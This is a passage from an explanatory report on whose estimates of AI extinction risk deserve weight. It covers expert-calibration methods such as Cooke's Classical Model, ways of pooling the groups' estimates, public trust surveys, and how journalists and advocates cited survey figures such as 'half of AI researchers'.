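- The person must have had a good opportunity to learn those signs, through long practice with rapid and clear feedback.

Nurses in newborn intensive care units meet both conditions. Some can recognise a dangerous infection before the blood test comes back positive, because they have seen many sick babies and soon find out whether they were right. People who pick shares fail the regularity condition, since the price would already reflect any reliable public sign that a share was about to rise. Kahneman and Klein say long-range political forecasting fails it too. Superforecasters have since shown that people can forecast politics fairly well a year or so ahead, but forecasts of extinction by 2100 look much further ahead.

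People can also be skilled at one task and much less skilled at a closely related one. Weather forecasters are better at predicting rain than hail, and auditors who are good with accounts may be much worse at spotting fraud. Kahneman and Klein call this fractionated expertise and think it is normal. People risk carrying their confidence from a task they have mastered to a similar-looking one that they haven't.

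Machine learning researchers often find out within days or weeks whether a training method works. Alignment specialists who run experiments learn whether a safety technique works on today's models, and superforecasters regularly get scores on their forecasts. Economists and policy scholars may wait years for results that are still open to dispute. All of these groups have had chances to learn something relevant, but nobody has seen a society lose control of a highly advanced AI, and it would take more than one case to learn the warning signs.

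So no group meets the feedback condition on extinction, and it is unclear whether the regularity condition holds. Confidence does not make up for this. Kahneman and Klein warn that flimsy evidence can make people very confident if it is repetitive and coherent, which is a risk for any group whose members keep hearing the same arguments.

These conditions apply to intuition, but people can sometimes solve an unfamiliar problem by reasoning. The engineers who first landed a spacecraft on the Moon had no earlier successful landing to learn from, but they had well-tested physics. An alignment specialist might likewise reason correctly about AI that doesn't exist yet, but there is no comparably well-tested theory of how such AI would behave or how governments would respond to it.

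### Practising a field and being able to discuss it

The sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans distinguish contributory expertise, which is enough skill to do original work in a field, from interactional expertise, which is enough understanding to discuss that work competently with the people who do it. A sociologist who has spent years among physicists may have interactional expertise in physics without being able to run an experiment.

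Neither kind of expertise requires a formal qualification. After radioactive fallout from the Chernobyl disaster reached the hills of Cumbria, in northern England, government scientists largely ignored the local sheep farmers, who knew things the scientists didn't about how sheep and rainwater behave on those hills. Collins and Evans count the farmers as contributory experts. They give scientists who speak outside their own specialism no more authority than any other member of the public.

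By this standard, no group has contributory expertise in every step from building very capable AI to extinction. Even alignment specialists, who do original work on how AI systems go wrong, seldom do any on epidemics, nuclear war or the behaviour of governments.

Somebody still has to put the links together, and the most useful qualification for that is interactional expertise in several fields. Alignment specialists who have read widely may have it, as may some of the sceptical superforecasters in the adversarial collaboration, who could summarise their opponents' case well. ESPAI respondents who had hardly thought about the subject are unlikely to have it. But this is a way of choosing individuals, and the best might come from any of the groups.

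### Testing experts on questions with known answers

Roger Cooke, a specialist in risk analysis, developed a method that ignores reputation and weights experts by how well they do on a test. Analysts have used it on subjects from volcanoes to public health. It has four steps:

1. The analysts write the questions they want answered, plus test questions from the same field. They know the answers to the test questions, or soon will, but the experts don't.
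2. For each question, the experts give a middle estimate and a range that they are 90% sure contains the true value.
3. The analysts score each expert's test answers for calibration and informativeness.
4. They multiply the two scores to set each expert's weight, and use the weights to combine the answers to the real questions. Experts with very poor calibration get no weight.

Calibration measures whether the true values fall where the expert said they would. With ten questions, a well-calibrated expert should expect one true value to land outside the 90% ranges. Bad luck could produce three or more misses 7% of the time, four or more 1% of the time, and five or more only 0.2% of the time. The calibration score is a probability of this kind, so it falls very quickly as the misses add up. (The full version also checks whether the middle estimates tend to be too high or too low.)

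Experts who give narrower ranges score higher on informativeness. If two experts are equally well calibrated, one who says that a hazard has reached between 5% and 10% of a population is more helpful than one who says between 3% and 90%. Informativeness usually differs between experts by a factor of about three, while calibration can differ by a factor of thousands or more, so an expert can't make up for poor calibration by giving narrow ranges.

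Colson and Cooke describe a study of the damage done by invasive species that ships brought into the Great Lakes. Nine experts answered 13 test questions about things like fish catches. One scored 0.45 for calibration and another 0.10, but the other seven scored below 0.001. Multiplying calibration by informativeness gave the top two scores of 0.124 and 0.068, so they received 65% and 35% of the weight and the rest got none. The weighted combination scored 0.93 for calibration, compared with 0.04 when all nine experts counted equally.

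Judging a method on the same questions that set its weights is risky, so a fairer check uses some of the test questions to set the weights and the others to judge the result. Cooke's weights beat equal weights in 26 of 33 studies checked this way. Only 87 of the roughly 320 experts in those studies had a calibration score above 0.05, which shows how much experts need testing.

This is probably the most principled way of weighting experts that anyone has tried, but it depends on good test questions. Colson and Cooke say these must closely resemble the real ones, because general-knowledge questions don't predict how well experts will do in their own field. An ideal subject is how poisonous a new substance is to humans, which nobody can ethically measure, but there may be measurements from other animals to start from. There is nothing as close for extinction from AI. Colson and Cooke also mention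 the view that nobody may be able to predict outcomes that depend heavily on human behaviour, as this one does.

The analysts could compare the groups' accuracy on substitute questions, such as next year's AI test scores or the cost of carbon removal. But in the XPT's accuracy check, the experts did better on AI and the superforecasters did better on climate technology, so the choice of questions could determine which group scored higher. People who wanted a particular answer would then argue about which questions to use instead of which group to trust.

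Cooke's method might work better on separate links. Test questions could cover how quickly regulators have responded to accidents, for example, and the resulting weights would apply only to forecasts of what regulators will do. This would take a lot of effort, because the method is fairly demanding even in ordinary use, according to Hanea and Nane's *An in-depth perspective on the Classical Model*. It also wouldn't help with the final links, where there are no results to test people on.

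### Averaging the groups anyway

Without test scores, people often combine the groups' answers by a fixed rule. The example below uses 25% for alignment specialists, 5% for machine learning researchers and 0.4% for superforecasters. These figures refer to different outcomes and dates, so the results only illustrate the arithmetic and are not estimates of the risk.

**Plain average.** Add the three figures and divide by three:

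(25% + 5% + 0.4%) ÷ 3 = 10.1%

**Geometric mean of the odds.** Turn each probability *p* into odds by calculating *p* ÷ (1 − *p*), which gives 0.3333, 0.0526 and 0.0040. Multiply these together to get about 0.0000705, then take the cube root, which is 0.0413. Finally, turn the odds back into a probability:

0.0413 ÷ 1.0413 = 4.0%

**Weighting by head count.** Multiply each figure by the number of people who took part, then divide by the total number of people:

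(59 × 25% + 2,778 × 5% + 89 × 0.4%) ÷ 2,926 = 5.3%

Changing one group's answer shows how differently the rules behave.

| Rule | Original figures | If superforecasters said 0.04% | If alignment specialists said 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 10.1% | 10.0% | 18.5% |
| Geometric mean of the odds | 4.0% | 1.9% | 5.6% |
| Head count | 5.3% | 5.3% | 5.8% |

The plain average makes sense for a reader who thinks one group is right but has no idea which. It barely changes if the superforecasters cut their estimate of extinction risk tenfold, because the highest estimate makes up most of the total.

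The geometric mean of the odds suits a reader who thinks all the groups are estimating the same risk imperfectly, and that an answer is as likely to be ten times too high as ten times too low. It gives small probabilities a lot of weight, perhaps too much, since a single group that answered zero would bring the result down to zero.

Weighting by head count assumes that every respondent is equally reliable and independent. Machine learning researchers make up 95% of respondents, so they almost entirely determine the result. Weighting this way also makes the result depend on the survey's budget. If only 100 researchers had replied to ESPAI and their median had still been 5%, the pooled figure would be 8.1%, although nobody's opinion would be different.

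A participant in the discussion of *Dissolving AI Risk*, an essay on uncertainty about AI risk, preferred the geometric mean of the odds as a default but conceded that there was a reasonable argument for plain averages. Even if everyone agreed on one of these rules, somebody would still have to make the judgements it applies, such as which groups to include. Adding Metaculus users as a fourth group, at 1.9%, lowers the plain average from 10.1% to 8.1%.

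### Are the probabilities any use for policy?

Some critics reject any attempt to put a probability on human extinction from AI. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argue that forecasters can justify a probability in only three ways, and that none of them works for this risk.

One way to estimate a risk is to count similar past events, as car insurers do, but nothing similar enough to extinction from AI has happened. Another is to calculate it from a reliable theory. Scientists can estimate the risk from large asteroids because they have seen thousands of small impacts and understand the physics that connects small impacts to large ones. There is no such theory for AI. That leaves personal judgement, which a forecaster might defend by pointing to a good record on other questions.

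Narayanan and Kapoor reply that a good record reveals almost nothing about skill with tiny probabilities. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, except that one of them never goes below 1%. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 100%, it would take around a trillion forecasts to be 95% sure that the better forecaster had the better Brier score. (A different scoring rule reduces this to about a hundred million.)

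Those numbers are so large partly because few of the imagined events are rare, and partly because the two forecasters face different events. If both forecast the same events, all with a true chance below 1%, roughly a thousand events would be enough. So this skill can feasibly be tested for risks that aren't too far below 1%, though the test wouldn't answer Narayanan and Kapoor's point about the lack of similar cases.

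Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the estimates are too high, because people who worry about AI are more likely to become AI safety researchers or take up forecasting. This is plausible for safety researchers, but less so for the XPT's superforecasters, few of whom had been to an effective altruism meetup. Narayanan and Kapoor would trust forecasters over AI experts if forced to choose, but the XPT's later accuracy check gives little reason to do so.

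They conclude that a state shouldn't restrict people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject, so anyone who wants to restrict AI development has to justify the risk estimate behind the proposal. They favour policies that would do some good even if the risk were negligible. They also say that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk. A reader commented below the essay that uncertainty is a problem for both sides. If nobody can estimate the risk reliably, it is hard to be confident that restrictions would increase it.

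*A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* (Hickman, 2024) defends putting probabilities on rare and unprecedented events, including for policy. Hickman worked for Metaculus, which publishes such forecasts, so this view is not disinterested. The paper also argues that explicit forecasts make people accountable, because others can see who keeps getting AI progress right. That argument works for forecasts of AI progress but not for forecasts of extinction.

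A better reply is the one Katja Grace gives in defence of ESPAI, that governments act on some estimate whether or not they state it. Imagine a safety rule that would cost $10 billion and remove a tenth of the risk of extinction. If a government is willing to spend $1 million to save a life, then saving eight billion people is worth $8,000 trillion. The rule is worth its cost if the risk is above this level:

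$10 billion ÷ (0.1 × $8,000 trillion) = 0.00125%, or 1 in 80,000

A government that rejects the rule as too expensive acts as though the risk is lower than that, even if its ministers insist that nobody can estimate it.

This kind of calculation also shows when the choice of experts matters. All three groups' figures are far above 1 in 80,000, so the choice makes no difference for the $10 billion rule. For a pause in AI development that cost $10 trillion and had the same effect, the threshold would be 1.25%. Taken at face value, the figures from alignment specialists and machine learning researchers would support the pause, but the superforecasters' figure would not.

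Narayanan and Kapoor distrust such sums. When the possible loss is this large, even a tiny probability seems to justify drastic action, and they compare this reasoning to Pascal's wager, the argument that any chance of an eternity in hell is reason enough to believe in God. The sums also depend on the assumption that the policy would remove a tenth of the risk. If restrictions made AI more dangerous, as Narayanan and Kapoor expect, a higher estimate of the risk would be a stronger reason to avoid them. ESPAI, the Summit poll and the XPT's main forecasts estimate the risk, but a government would also need to know how much a given policy would change it.

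## Whom does the public regard as an expert on AI risk?

Goldman set out how a layperson ought to choose between experts, but someone who hears a warning about AI on the news may know only the speaker's name and job. They have to judge from these whether the speaker knows about the danger (competence) and would tell the truth about it (trustworthiness). In a social psychology textbook published by Macmillan, a person with both qualities has source credibility, which makes their message especially persuasive.

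The chief executive of an AI company may well seem competent but not trustworthy, because the job brings both inside knowledge and a large financial interest.

*The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness* (Hovland and Weiss, 1951) reports the classic experiment on source credibility. Yale students read booklets of four short articles on topical questions, such as whether anyone could yet build a practical atomic submarine. Different students read the same article with different sources named at the end. The submarine article was credited either to Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who had led the development of the atomic bomb, or to the Soviet newspaper Pravda. Oppenheimer was considered trustworthy by 94% of students, and Pravda by 1%.

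The students learned almost as much from distrusted sources as from trusted ones, answering 82% of factual questions correctly compared with 84%. But articles with a trusted name changed their opinions in the intended direction much more often. This happened in 23% of cases, compared with 6.6% for articles with a distrusted name, after subtracting the cases where opinions moved the other way.

Four weeks later the advantage had gone, with figures of about 12% for trusted sources and 14% for distrusted ones. Hovland and Weiss thought students still remembered some of the arguments but no longer connected them with the source they had rejected. Psychologists call this the sleeper effect. Someone who dismisses an executive's warning about AI as marketing might therefore find the same idea more plausible a month later. However, Hovland and Weiss didn't expect the effect when people firmly associate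 a position with its source, as they may with executives who have given the same warning for years.

These results come from only 61 students, and they varied by topic. On the future of cinemas, a gossip columnist whom most students distrusted changed slightly more minds than Fortune magazine did. The experiment also can't separate judgements of knowledge from judgements of honesty. Students rated only the sources' trustworthiness, but Oppenheimer presumably seemed both more knowledgeable and more honest than Pravda.

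### Competent but not trusted

More recent surveys ask about the two qualities separately. *Public perceptions of AI science and scientists relatively more negative* (Walter, Ophir and colleagues, 2025) reports what 1,716 US adults thought of AI scientists and of scientists in general in February 2025. The respondents came from a national panel run by the Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania. The table shows average scores on a scale of 1 to 5, where higher is always more favourable.

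| Quality | AI scientists | Scientists in general |
|---|---|---|
| Competent | 3.65 | 3.91 |
| Trustworthy | 2.97 | 3.56 |
| Unbiased in their own area | 2.79 | 3.24 |
| Share the respondent's values | 2.67 | 3.19 |
| Avoid unintended consequences | 2.33 | 2.85 |

AI scientists scored well above the midpoint of 3 for competence but just below it for trustworthiness. They trailed other scientists by 0.59 points on trustworthiness, more than twice the gap on competence. So people seem to doubt AI scientists' motives and caution more than their ability. Another year of familiarity with AI had barely changed the trustworthiness score.

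Respondents rated AI scientists as a single group, and it is unclear whom they had in mind. Someone picturing a university professor might have given quite different scores from someone picturing an OpenAI engineer. It is also unclear whether the low score for trustworthiness means that people would doubt scientists' warnings of extinction. Someone who distrusts AI scientists because they seem reckless might readily believe one who admits that the work is dangerous.

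### Whom people trust to speak about AI

In October 2025, the public relations firm Edelman surveyed about 1,000 people in each of five countries on how much they trusted various people "to tell you the truth about generative AI". Its report, *Trust and Artificial Intelligence at a Crossroads* (2025), gives the percentage who trusted each.

| Who is speaking | US | UK | Germany | Brazil | China |
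|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friends and family | 71% | 71% | 60% | 69% | 88% |
| Someone like me | 68% | 68% | 62% | 78% | 87% |
| Scientists or AI researchers | 53% | 60% | 55% | 72% | 87% |
| My own chief executive (employees only) | 50% | 52% | 46% | 67% | 83% |
| Chief executives in general | 27% | 32% | 33% | 54% | 83% |
| Government leaders | 24% | 28% | 29% | 38% | Not asked |

Americans were about twice as likely to trust scientists or AI researchers as they were to trust chief executives in general. But they trusted their friends and family most, presumably not for their knowledge of AI. The question was about telling the truth, so it mainly measures perceived honesty. A poll that asked who knows most about AI might produce nearly the opposite order, with chief executives of AI companies near the top.

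American employees also trusted their own chief executive almost as much as they trusted scientists, so people seem to distrust executives as a group more than the individual executives they know. This does little to help the heads of AI companies, because most of their audience has never met them.

The category "scientists or AI researchers" includes both academics and company staff. An earlier survey by Edelman (2024) separated company experts from scientists, but it asked about new technologies in general. On average across 26 countries, 74% of respondents trusted scientists to tell the truth about new technologies, 66% trusted a company's technical experts and 51% trusted chief executives. The figures were 54% for representatives of non-governmental organisations, 47% for journalists and 45% for government leaders. If the same order holds for AI, a warning from a company researcher such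 as Evan Hubinger should carry more weight with the public than one from the company's chief executive, but somewhat less than one from a professor.

Ries, of Edelman, told Fortune (2024) that people trust scientists and their own peers partly because both seem relatively independent of money and politics. This fits the Annenberg panel's results, in which respondents rated AI scientists lower than other scientists on being unbiased. Many of the best-known AI researchers work or have worked for companies, so they may have lost some of the independence that people value in scientists.

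### Warnings from people with something to gain

None of those surveys asked about extinction. A poll of 2,064 US adults for Politico came closer. It ran from 13 to 15 September 2026, a few days after the warnings from current and former Anthropic staff. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports that about half said AI leaders who warn that the technology could kill humanity genuinely believe it. Another 26% thought the warnings were marketing to make AI products seem more powerful or important, and about a quarter gave neither answer.

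A sincere executive might still put profit before safety, so people can believe that an executive is sincere without fully trusting them. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September, found that 73% of respondents were concerned about a potential threat from AI to human survival and 86% supported independent safety standards for AI companies. Gallup (2026), in research with Bentley University, also found that Americans had become less likely to trust businesses to use AI responsibly. Many people therefore seem to accept the leaders' account of the danger but not to see them as the right people to manage it.

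Public concern doesn't depend entirely on believing AI leaders. In the Politico poll, 63% saw at least a moderate risk that advanced AI would eventually destroy humanity. If only half of respondents thought the leaders were sincere, at least 13% must have seen such a risk without thinking so.

Whether listeners should discount a warning from someone with a financial interest depends on whether they think that person gains more from raising alarm or from reassuring people. Suppose a listener considers a new AI system equally likely to be dangerous or safe, and an executive can tell which with 90% accuracy. But there is a 50% chance that the executive will say whatever suits the company.

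If reassurance suits the company, only an honest executive would call the system dangerous. The listener can then be 90% sure that it is. If alarm suits the company, because it makes the product sound powerful, the listener will also hear warnings from dishonest executives:

- Chance of a warning if the system is dangerous: 0.5 × 90% + 0.5 × 100% = 95%
- Chance of a warning if it is safe: 0.5 × 10% + 0.5 × 100% = 55%
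- Chance that the system is dangerous, given a warning: 95 ÷ (95 + 55) = 63%

The listener has the same opinion of the executive's knowledge and honesty in both cases, but the warning is much more convincing when it goes against the company's interest. The 26% who called the leaders' warnings marketing evidently think alarm benefits the companies. Telling them that a speaker owns shares would probably confirm their suspicion. A listener who thinks warnings frighten investors away might trust the speaker more on learning the same fact.

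A careful listener would reason that way, but real audiences may not. The 1951 experiment can't show whether they do, because Hovland and Weiss chose sources who could plausibly have argued either side. The Politico poll treated "AI leaders" as a group, so it doesn't show whether people find someone like Jacob Coxon more credible because he gave up a large potential shareholding when he left Anthropic.

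Citing other people's warnings may not always persuade the public. Engagious' *AI message testing August 2026* (2026) describes an earlier round of tests in which messages that cited others' warnings as a reason to worry about catastrophic risks failed to make a plausible case for concern. Respondents still supported all six proposed policies, including incident reporting and a "kill switch" for use in a crisis, whether or not they worried about catastrophe. Messages citing different people might have done better, but campaigners shouldn't assume that a list of alarmed experts will persuade anyone.

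A more informative experiment would give everyone the same short warning, such as a 10% chance of extinction within ten years, and vary only what they were told about the speaker. Some participants would hear that it came from a professor, and others from an AI executive, a former employee or a superforecaster. Some would also learn what the speaker stood to gain or had given up. Everyone would rate the speaker's knowledge and honesty separately and estimate the risk themselves, then do both again a month later to test for a sleeper effect.

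Including a version with no named speaker would help. Hovland and Weiss had no such version, and they acknowledged that they couldn't tell whether trusted names had made the articles more persuasive or distrusted names had made them less so. The experiment would have to be much larger than theirs, because reliably detecting a difference of five percentage points can take about 1,600 people for each version. Four named speakers and an unnamed version would then require about 8,000 people, not counting any versions that mention money.

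### People find expertise in those who agree with them

People can also decide whether someone is an expert after hearing what that person thinks. Kahan, Jenkins-Smith and Braman (2010), in *Cultural Cognition of Scientific Consensus*, tested this with 1,500 US adults on three subjects: climate change, nuclear waste disposal, and laws that let people carry concealed handguns. They did not test it on AI.

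Kahan and colleagues first measured participants' cultural outlooks. Some participants were hierarchical and individualistic, meaning roughly that they respected traditional authority and disliked interference with markets and personal choices. Others were egalitarian and communitarian, and wanted a more equal society with more collective responsibility for people's welfare. Participants then saw a picture and the qualifications of an invented scientist, who had a doctorate from one leading university and a professorship at another. They read an extract from the scientist's book, which was randomly assigned to present the risk as high or low, while the qualifications stayed the same. Participants then said whether they considered the scientist a knowledgeable and trustworthy expert.

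On climate change, respondents' answers depended heavily on whether the scientist agreed with them. When the extract described climate change as an established danger, egalitarian communitarians were over 70 percentage points more likely than hierarchical individualists to call the scientist an expert. When it described the evidence as unsettled, hierarchical individualists were over 50 points more likely to do so. The gaps for nuclear waste were smaller but in the same direction.

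Both sides could therefore sincerely believe that they follow the experts. Each person remembers the scientists who agree with them as the real authorities and concludes that most experts are on their side. If people treat AI in the same way, someone already afraid of it will see Geoffrey Hinton as the authority and Yann LeCun as a crank, and a sceptic will do the reverse. Both men are pioneers of machine learning, so better credentials would do little to settle the disagreement.

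The effect is probably not as strong for AI, at least so far. Kahan and colleagues chose subjects on which Americans with different outlooks already disagreed, but opinions about AI don't yet split as clearly along those lines. In 2025, liberals' overall rating of AI scientists was only 0.28 points more favourable than conservatives' on Walter and colleagues' 5-point scale. The gap was 0.85 points for scientists in general, and 1.32 for climate scientists in 2023.

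A general distrust of scientists doesn't seem to stop people from worrying about AI. Eom, Mackey and colleagues (2026) surveyed 2,519 US adults in October 2025 for *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence*. Among Democrats, 49% considered AI mostly or very risky for society, as did 47% of Republicans, even though the parties differed in how much they trusted scientists to keep the public's interests in mind. People with a low regard for science as an institution were also about as worried as people with a high regard for it (53% and 48%).

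Regulation divides the parties more. In a survey of 1,330 US citizens in February and March 2026, 77% of Democrats and 53% of Republicans said the government had done too little to regulate AI, according to the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact* (2026). But more respondents said Kamala Harris and Donald Trump would have handled AI regulation about equally well than said so about any other issue in the survey. Many people evidently don't know which view of AI belongs to their party, so they can't use it to decide whether a scientist is on their side.

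This could change. By the time of the Politico poll, Trump had dismissed warnings of extinction, and 60% of his 2024 voters saw at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity, compared with 70% of Harris voters. The gap is still small, but it might grow if politicians keep taking opposite sides, and the public could then start to choose its AI experts by party. However, Kahan and colleagues sorted people by outlook instead of party, so there could be a cultural divide even if Democrats and Republicans hold similar views.

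### Can people tell the kinds of expert apart?

The reported risk can differ more than sixtyfold depending on whether machine learning researchers, alignment specialists or superforecasters are asked, so it matters whether the public knows that these are different groups. Neither Edelman nor Walter and colleagues offered respondents a separate category for safety researchers or forecasters, so their results can't show whether people would trust one of these groups more than another.

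Indirect evidence suggests that few people would know the difference. In a survey of 5,154 US adults in July 2026, described in Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026), 59% said they understood the basics of how AI works. Asked whether 12 statements about AI were accurate, respondents got an average of 48% right, about what guessing would produce if everyone had to choose one answer or the other. Among daily users, 82% said they understood the basics, but their average score was only 49%.

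People who know little about AI can still understand that building a machine is a different job from studying how it might fail. But job titles don't make the difference clear, since even surveys have used "AI researcher" for quite different people. Most of the AI experts in Field's survey barely knew the vocabulary of alignment research, so there is little reason to expect the public to recognise alignment research as a separate specialism. The term "superforecaster" is even less clear, and could easily suggest someone who claims to see the future.

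People also know of few individual scientists to compare. *Scientific risk communication about controversial issues influences public perceptions* cites research in which Americans could not name any living scientist. Most encounter scientists mainly in news reports, films and television programmes. Readers who see a headline about what "experts" think about extinction are therefore unlikely to ask which experts the journalist means, or to know what difference the answer would make.

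## How do journalists and advocates choose whom to quote?

Few readers can tell one kind of AI expert from another, so a journalist who writes "experts say" decides whose opinion they hear. That decision may matter more than it used to. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024) compares news coverage before and after ChatGPT's release and suggests that a larger share of mentions of AI now appear in sentences with quotations or comments.

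### Whom reporters quote

British coverage of AI already leaned heavily on companies in 2018, when J. Scott Brennen, Philip Howard and Rasmus Nielsen studied eight months of it in six news outlets. Nearly 60% of articles were about new industry products, announcements or initiatives, and 12% mentioned Elon Musk. According to the Oxford Internet Institute's press release, *UK media coverage of artificial intelligence dominated by industry and industry sources* (2018), 33% of articles relied on industry sources, mostly chief executives and other senior staff. Industry sources were nearly twice as common as academic ones and six times as common as government ones.

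Nielsen, in *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype*, gives the same 33% as the share of sources, not of articles. If every article quoted one executive and two professors, a third of the sources would come from industry, but all the articles would rely on it. Nielsen worked on the study, so this version is probably right, and the press release seems to have misreported what the percentage measures.

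Later studies found a similar pattern. Nielsen describes Canadian research that found very few critical voices in the coverage, and a review of 30 studies that found mostly positive coverage. In *Interrogating Mainstream Reporting on Artificial Intelligence*, Barakat (2024) studied New York Times articles on AI from January to March 2024. People in the commercial technology industry made up 67% of those quoted, while only 3.5% of the people mentioned came from civil society organisations. But these studies cover all kinds of AI news, including stories about new chatbots, which naturally quote the companies that made them.

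There is less evidence on existential risk in particular. Horváthová (2025), in *Sci-Fi-Pilled Male Myth-Making*, collected 196 articles from 33 British newspapers that mentioned the subject in the six months after ChatGPT's release. Most mentioned it only in passing. In the five that Horváthová read closely, the risk usually appeared as a quotation from somebody influential, often Sam Altman, Elon Musk or Geoffrey Hinton, with little explanation of how extinction might happen. One of the five, headlined "AI same risk as nuclear wars, experts warn", reported the 2023 statement organised by the Center for AI Safety. The signatories had agreed that both dangers should be global priorities, not that they were equally likely. Five articles are a very small sample, and Horváthová openly opposes the focus on distant catastrophes, so somebody should repeat the study on a larger scale.

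Opinion pages seem to work differently, at least in Sweden. In *Setting the AI Agenda*, Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2024) found 74 opinion articles about AI in Swedish newspapers up to October 2023, only 11 of which focused on long-term or existential risk. Academics wrote eight of the 11 and co-wrote two more with people from industry. None of these academics was a computer scientist, although computer science was the most common discipline among the academics who wrote about AI. One mathematician wrote four of the articles, so a single author can supply much of what a country's newspaper readers hear about extinction.

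### Why the same names keep coming up

Reporters on a deadline need people who will talk to them that day. Large companies have press offices to arrange interviews, and most professors don't. Brennen also pointed to cuts in specialist science and technology reporting, which presumably left more of the coverage to journalists with few contacts in universities.

Sources also seek out journalists and film-makers. Techdirt's *The AI Doc’s Falsehoods And False Balance* (2026) describes an example involving a documentary that reached cinemas in March 2026. Tristan Harris, co-founder of the Center for Humane Technology, approached the producers after ChatGPT's release, and they decided to make a film about AI after watching one of his talks. Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic gave interviews. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta declined, and Musk agreed but did not turn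 up.

Fame and rank help a person get quoted because the journalist doesn't have to explain why they are worth hearing. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) illustrates the range of estimates with Hinton (10% to 20%), Musk (as high as 20%) and Amodei (25%), and includes no survey results. The three figures don't all describe the same outcome, since Amodei's was for things going "really, really badly".

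Reporters also need something new to report. ESPAI's median for extremely bad outcomes was 5% in 2016, 2022 and 2023, which gave them little to write about after the first survey. A researcher who resigns in protest is a much better story, and by Axios' count Jacob Coxon's resignation post drew over 110 million views. It also helps if the news is frightening. The science writer Matthew Hutson remarks in Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic* that people naturally engage more with threatening news than with positive news about AI.

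Finally, a number is easy to quote. Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) reproduces posts by company staff along with their view counts. Evan Hubinger's post, which put the chance of extinction within a decade at over 10%, had 40.2 million views. About three hours later, Jason Wolfe of OpenAI wrote that he didn't know his probability of "literal extinction", but thought humanity would be lucky to avoid all the ways AI could go badly. That post had 506,000 views, about an eightieth as many. Hubinger's more impressive job title and earlier reply may account for some of the difference, but "over 10%" is also easier to fit in a headline than Wolfe's answer.

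People who won't put a number on the risk may be missing from the coverage, much as non-respondents are missing from a survey's results. If they refuse because they are unsure, the public will hear mainly from people who are unusually confident.

### What campaigners and critics want

Some campaigners choose messengers for their audience. ControlAI, a group that campaigns on extinction risk, pays online creators to talk about the subject. Its founder, Andrea Miotti, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that there is a "massive awareness gap with the public" and that people get much of their information from creators. The group's own YouTube videos drew just over 8,000 views in 2025 and 2026, while one paid collaboration drew 1.6 million. Judged by reach alone, a popular presenter can be more useful to a campaign than a professor, whatever the presenter knows about AI.

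After AI leaders signed the 2023 statement, Columbia Journalism Review wrote that experts may not agree that AI is an existential threat, but their debate seems to make it an existential question, which journalists may have to get used to covering. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communication researcher, worries in Techdirt that such coverage flatters one side. Weiss-Blatt complains that a documentary put Fei-Fei Li, a pioneering computer scientist, next to Eliezer Yudkowsky, "an author of a Harry Potter fanfic", and presented this as balance.

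The charge of false balance is convincing when a field has largely settled a question, as climate scientists have on the causes of global warming. It is less convincing for extinction from AI, because machine learning researchers' own estimates of the risk range from 0% to 70% or more. Yudkowsky has written about the dangers of AI for more than two decades, so introducing him as a fan fiction writer makes him sound unqualified without any argument about what he knows.

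Weiss-Blatt's call for background checks is more persuasive. The documentary presents Harris as standing between the optimists and the pessimists, but his organisation had received $500,000 from the Future of Life Institute, partly for "messaging cohesion" among people working on existential risk. Viewers might have wanted to know that, and also what each chief executive stood to gain from the public's view of AI.

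### "Half of AI researchers"

Harris had already helped spread one of the best-known claims about expert opinion on AI. In April 2023 he released *The AI Dilemma*, a video of a talk he gave with Aza Raskin. The talk mentioned three times that half of "over 700 top academics and researchers" saw at least a 10% chance of human extinction from AI, or from people's inability to control it. Harris repeated the claim on NBC, on his podcast, and in a New York Times article with Raskin and the historian Yuval Noah Harari. The physicist Max Tegmark used it in Time. In Techdirt's *Like The Social Dilemma Did, The AI Dilemma Seeks To Mislead You*, Weiss-Blatt traced the claim to ESPAI's 2022 round.

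In that round, 738 people (17% of those contacted) replied, but only some received a direct question about extinction. One version, with 149 answers, was about AI advances causing "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Another, with 162 answers, was about the same outcome resulting from human inability to control AI. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell pointed out that only 81 people put the probability at 10% or higher. That is exactly half of 162, so the slogan seems to come from the version about control.

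Harris and others left out a good deal:

- Half of 162 people gave this answer, not half of over 700.
- More than four-fifths of the researchers contacted didn't reply.
- The outcome included disempowerment, which people could survive.
- The question had no time limit.
- The version that didn't mention control had a median of 5%, half as high.

When Harris promoted the video on Twitter, he added a picture of a crashed aeroplane and shortened the claim further: "50% thought there was a 10% chance EVERYONE DIES". Axios made a similar comparison in 2026, asking readers to imagine Boeing's head of safety warning of a one-in-ten chance of catastrophe. The comparison conveys how alarming such odds would be, but aircraft engineers can calculate risks using data from millions of flights, and nobody has comparable data for AI.

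Weiss-Blatt calls the claim false and thinks the newspapers should have corrected it. The small number of respondents draws much of the criticism but is one of the lesser problems. With a random sample of 162, chance would typically shift the result by no more than about eight percentage points either way. When 661 people answered the same question in 2023, 51% gave at least 10%, so "half" was about right for the people who reply to such surveys. The more serious faults are that the researchers who didn't reply may think differently, and that nobody knows how much of the probability in each answer was for extinction.

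"Half" could also come from Grace (2022), *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?*, which reported that 48% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to an "extremely bad" long-run outcome, such as extinction. The share fell to 38% in 2023, so a slogan based on the 2022 result would have been out of date within about a year.

Critics also exaggerate when they claim that only a handful of ESPAI's respondents answered any question about extinction. AI Impacts replies that at least 95% answered some version of each type of question that mentioned extinction. These critics may have looked at one of the three versions of the direct question and assumed that everyone who hadn't received it had skipped it.

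### "Only 3% of AI researchers"

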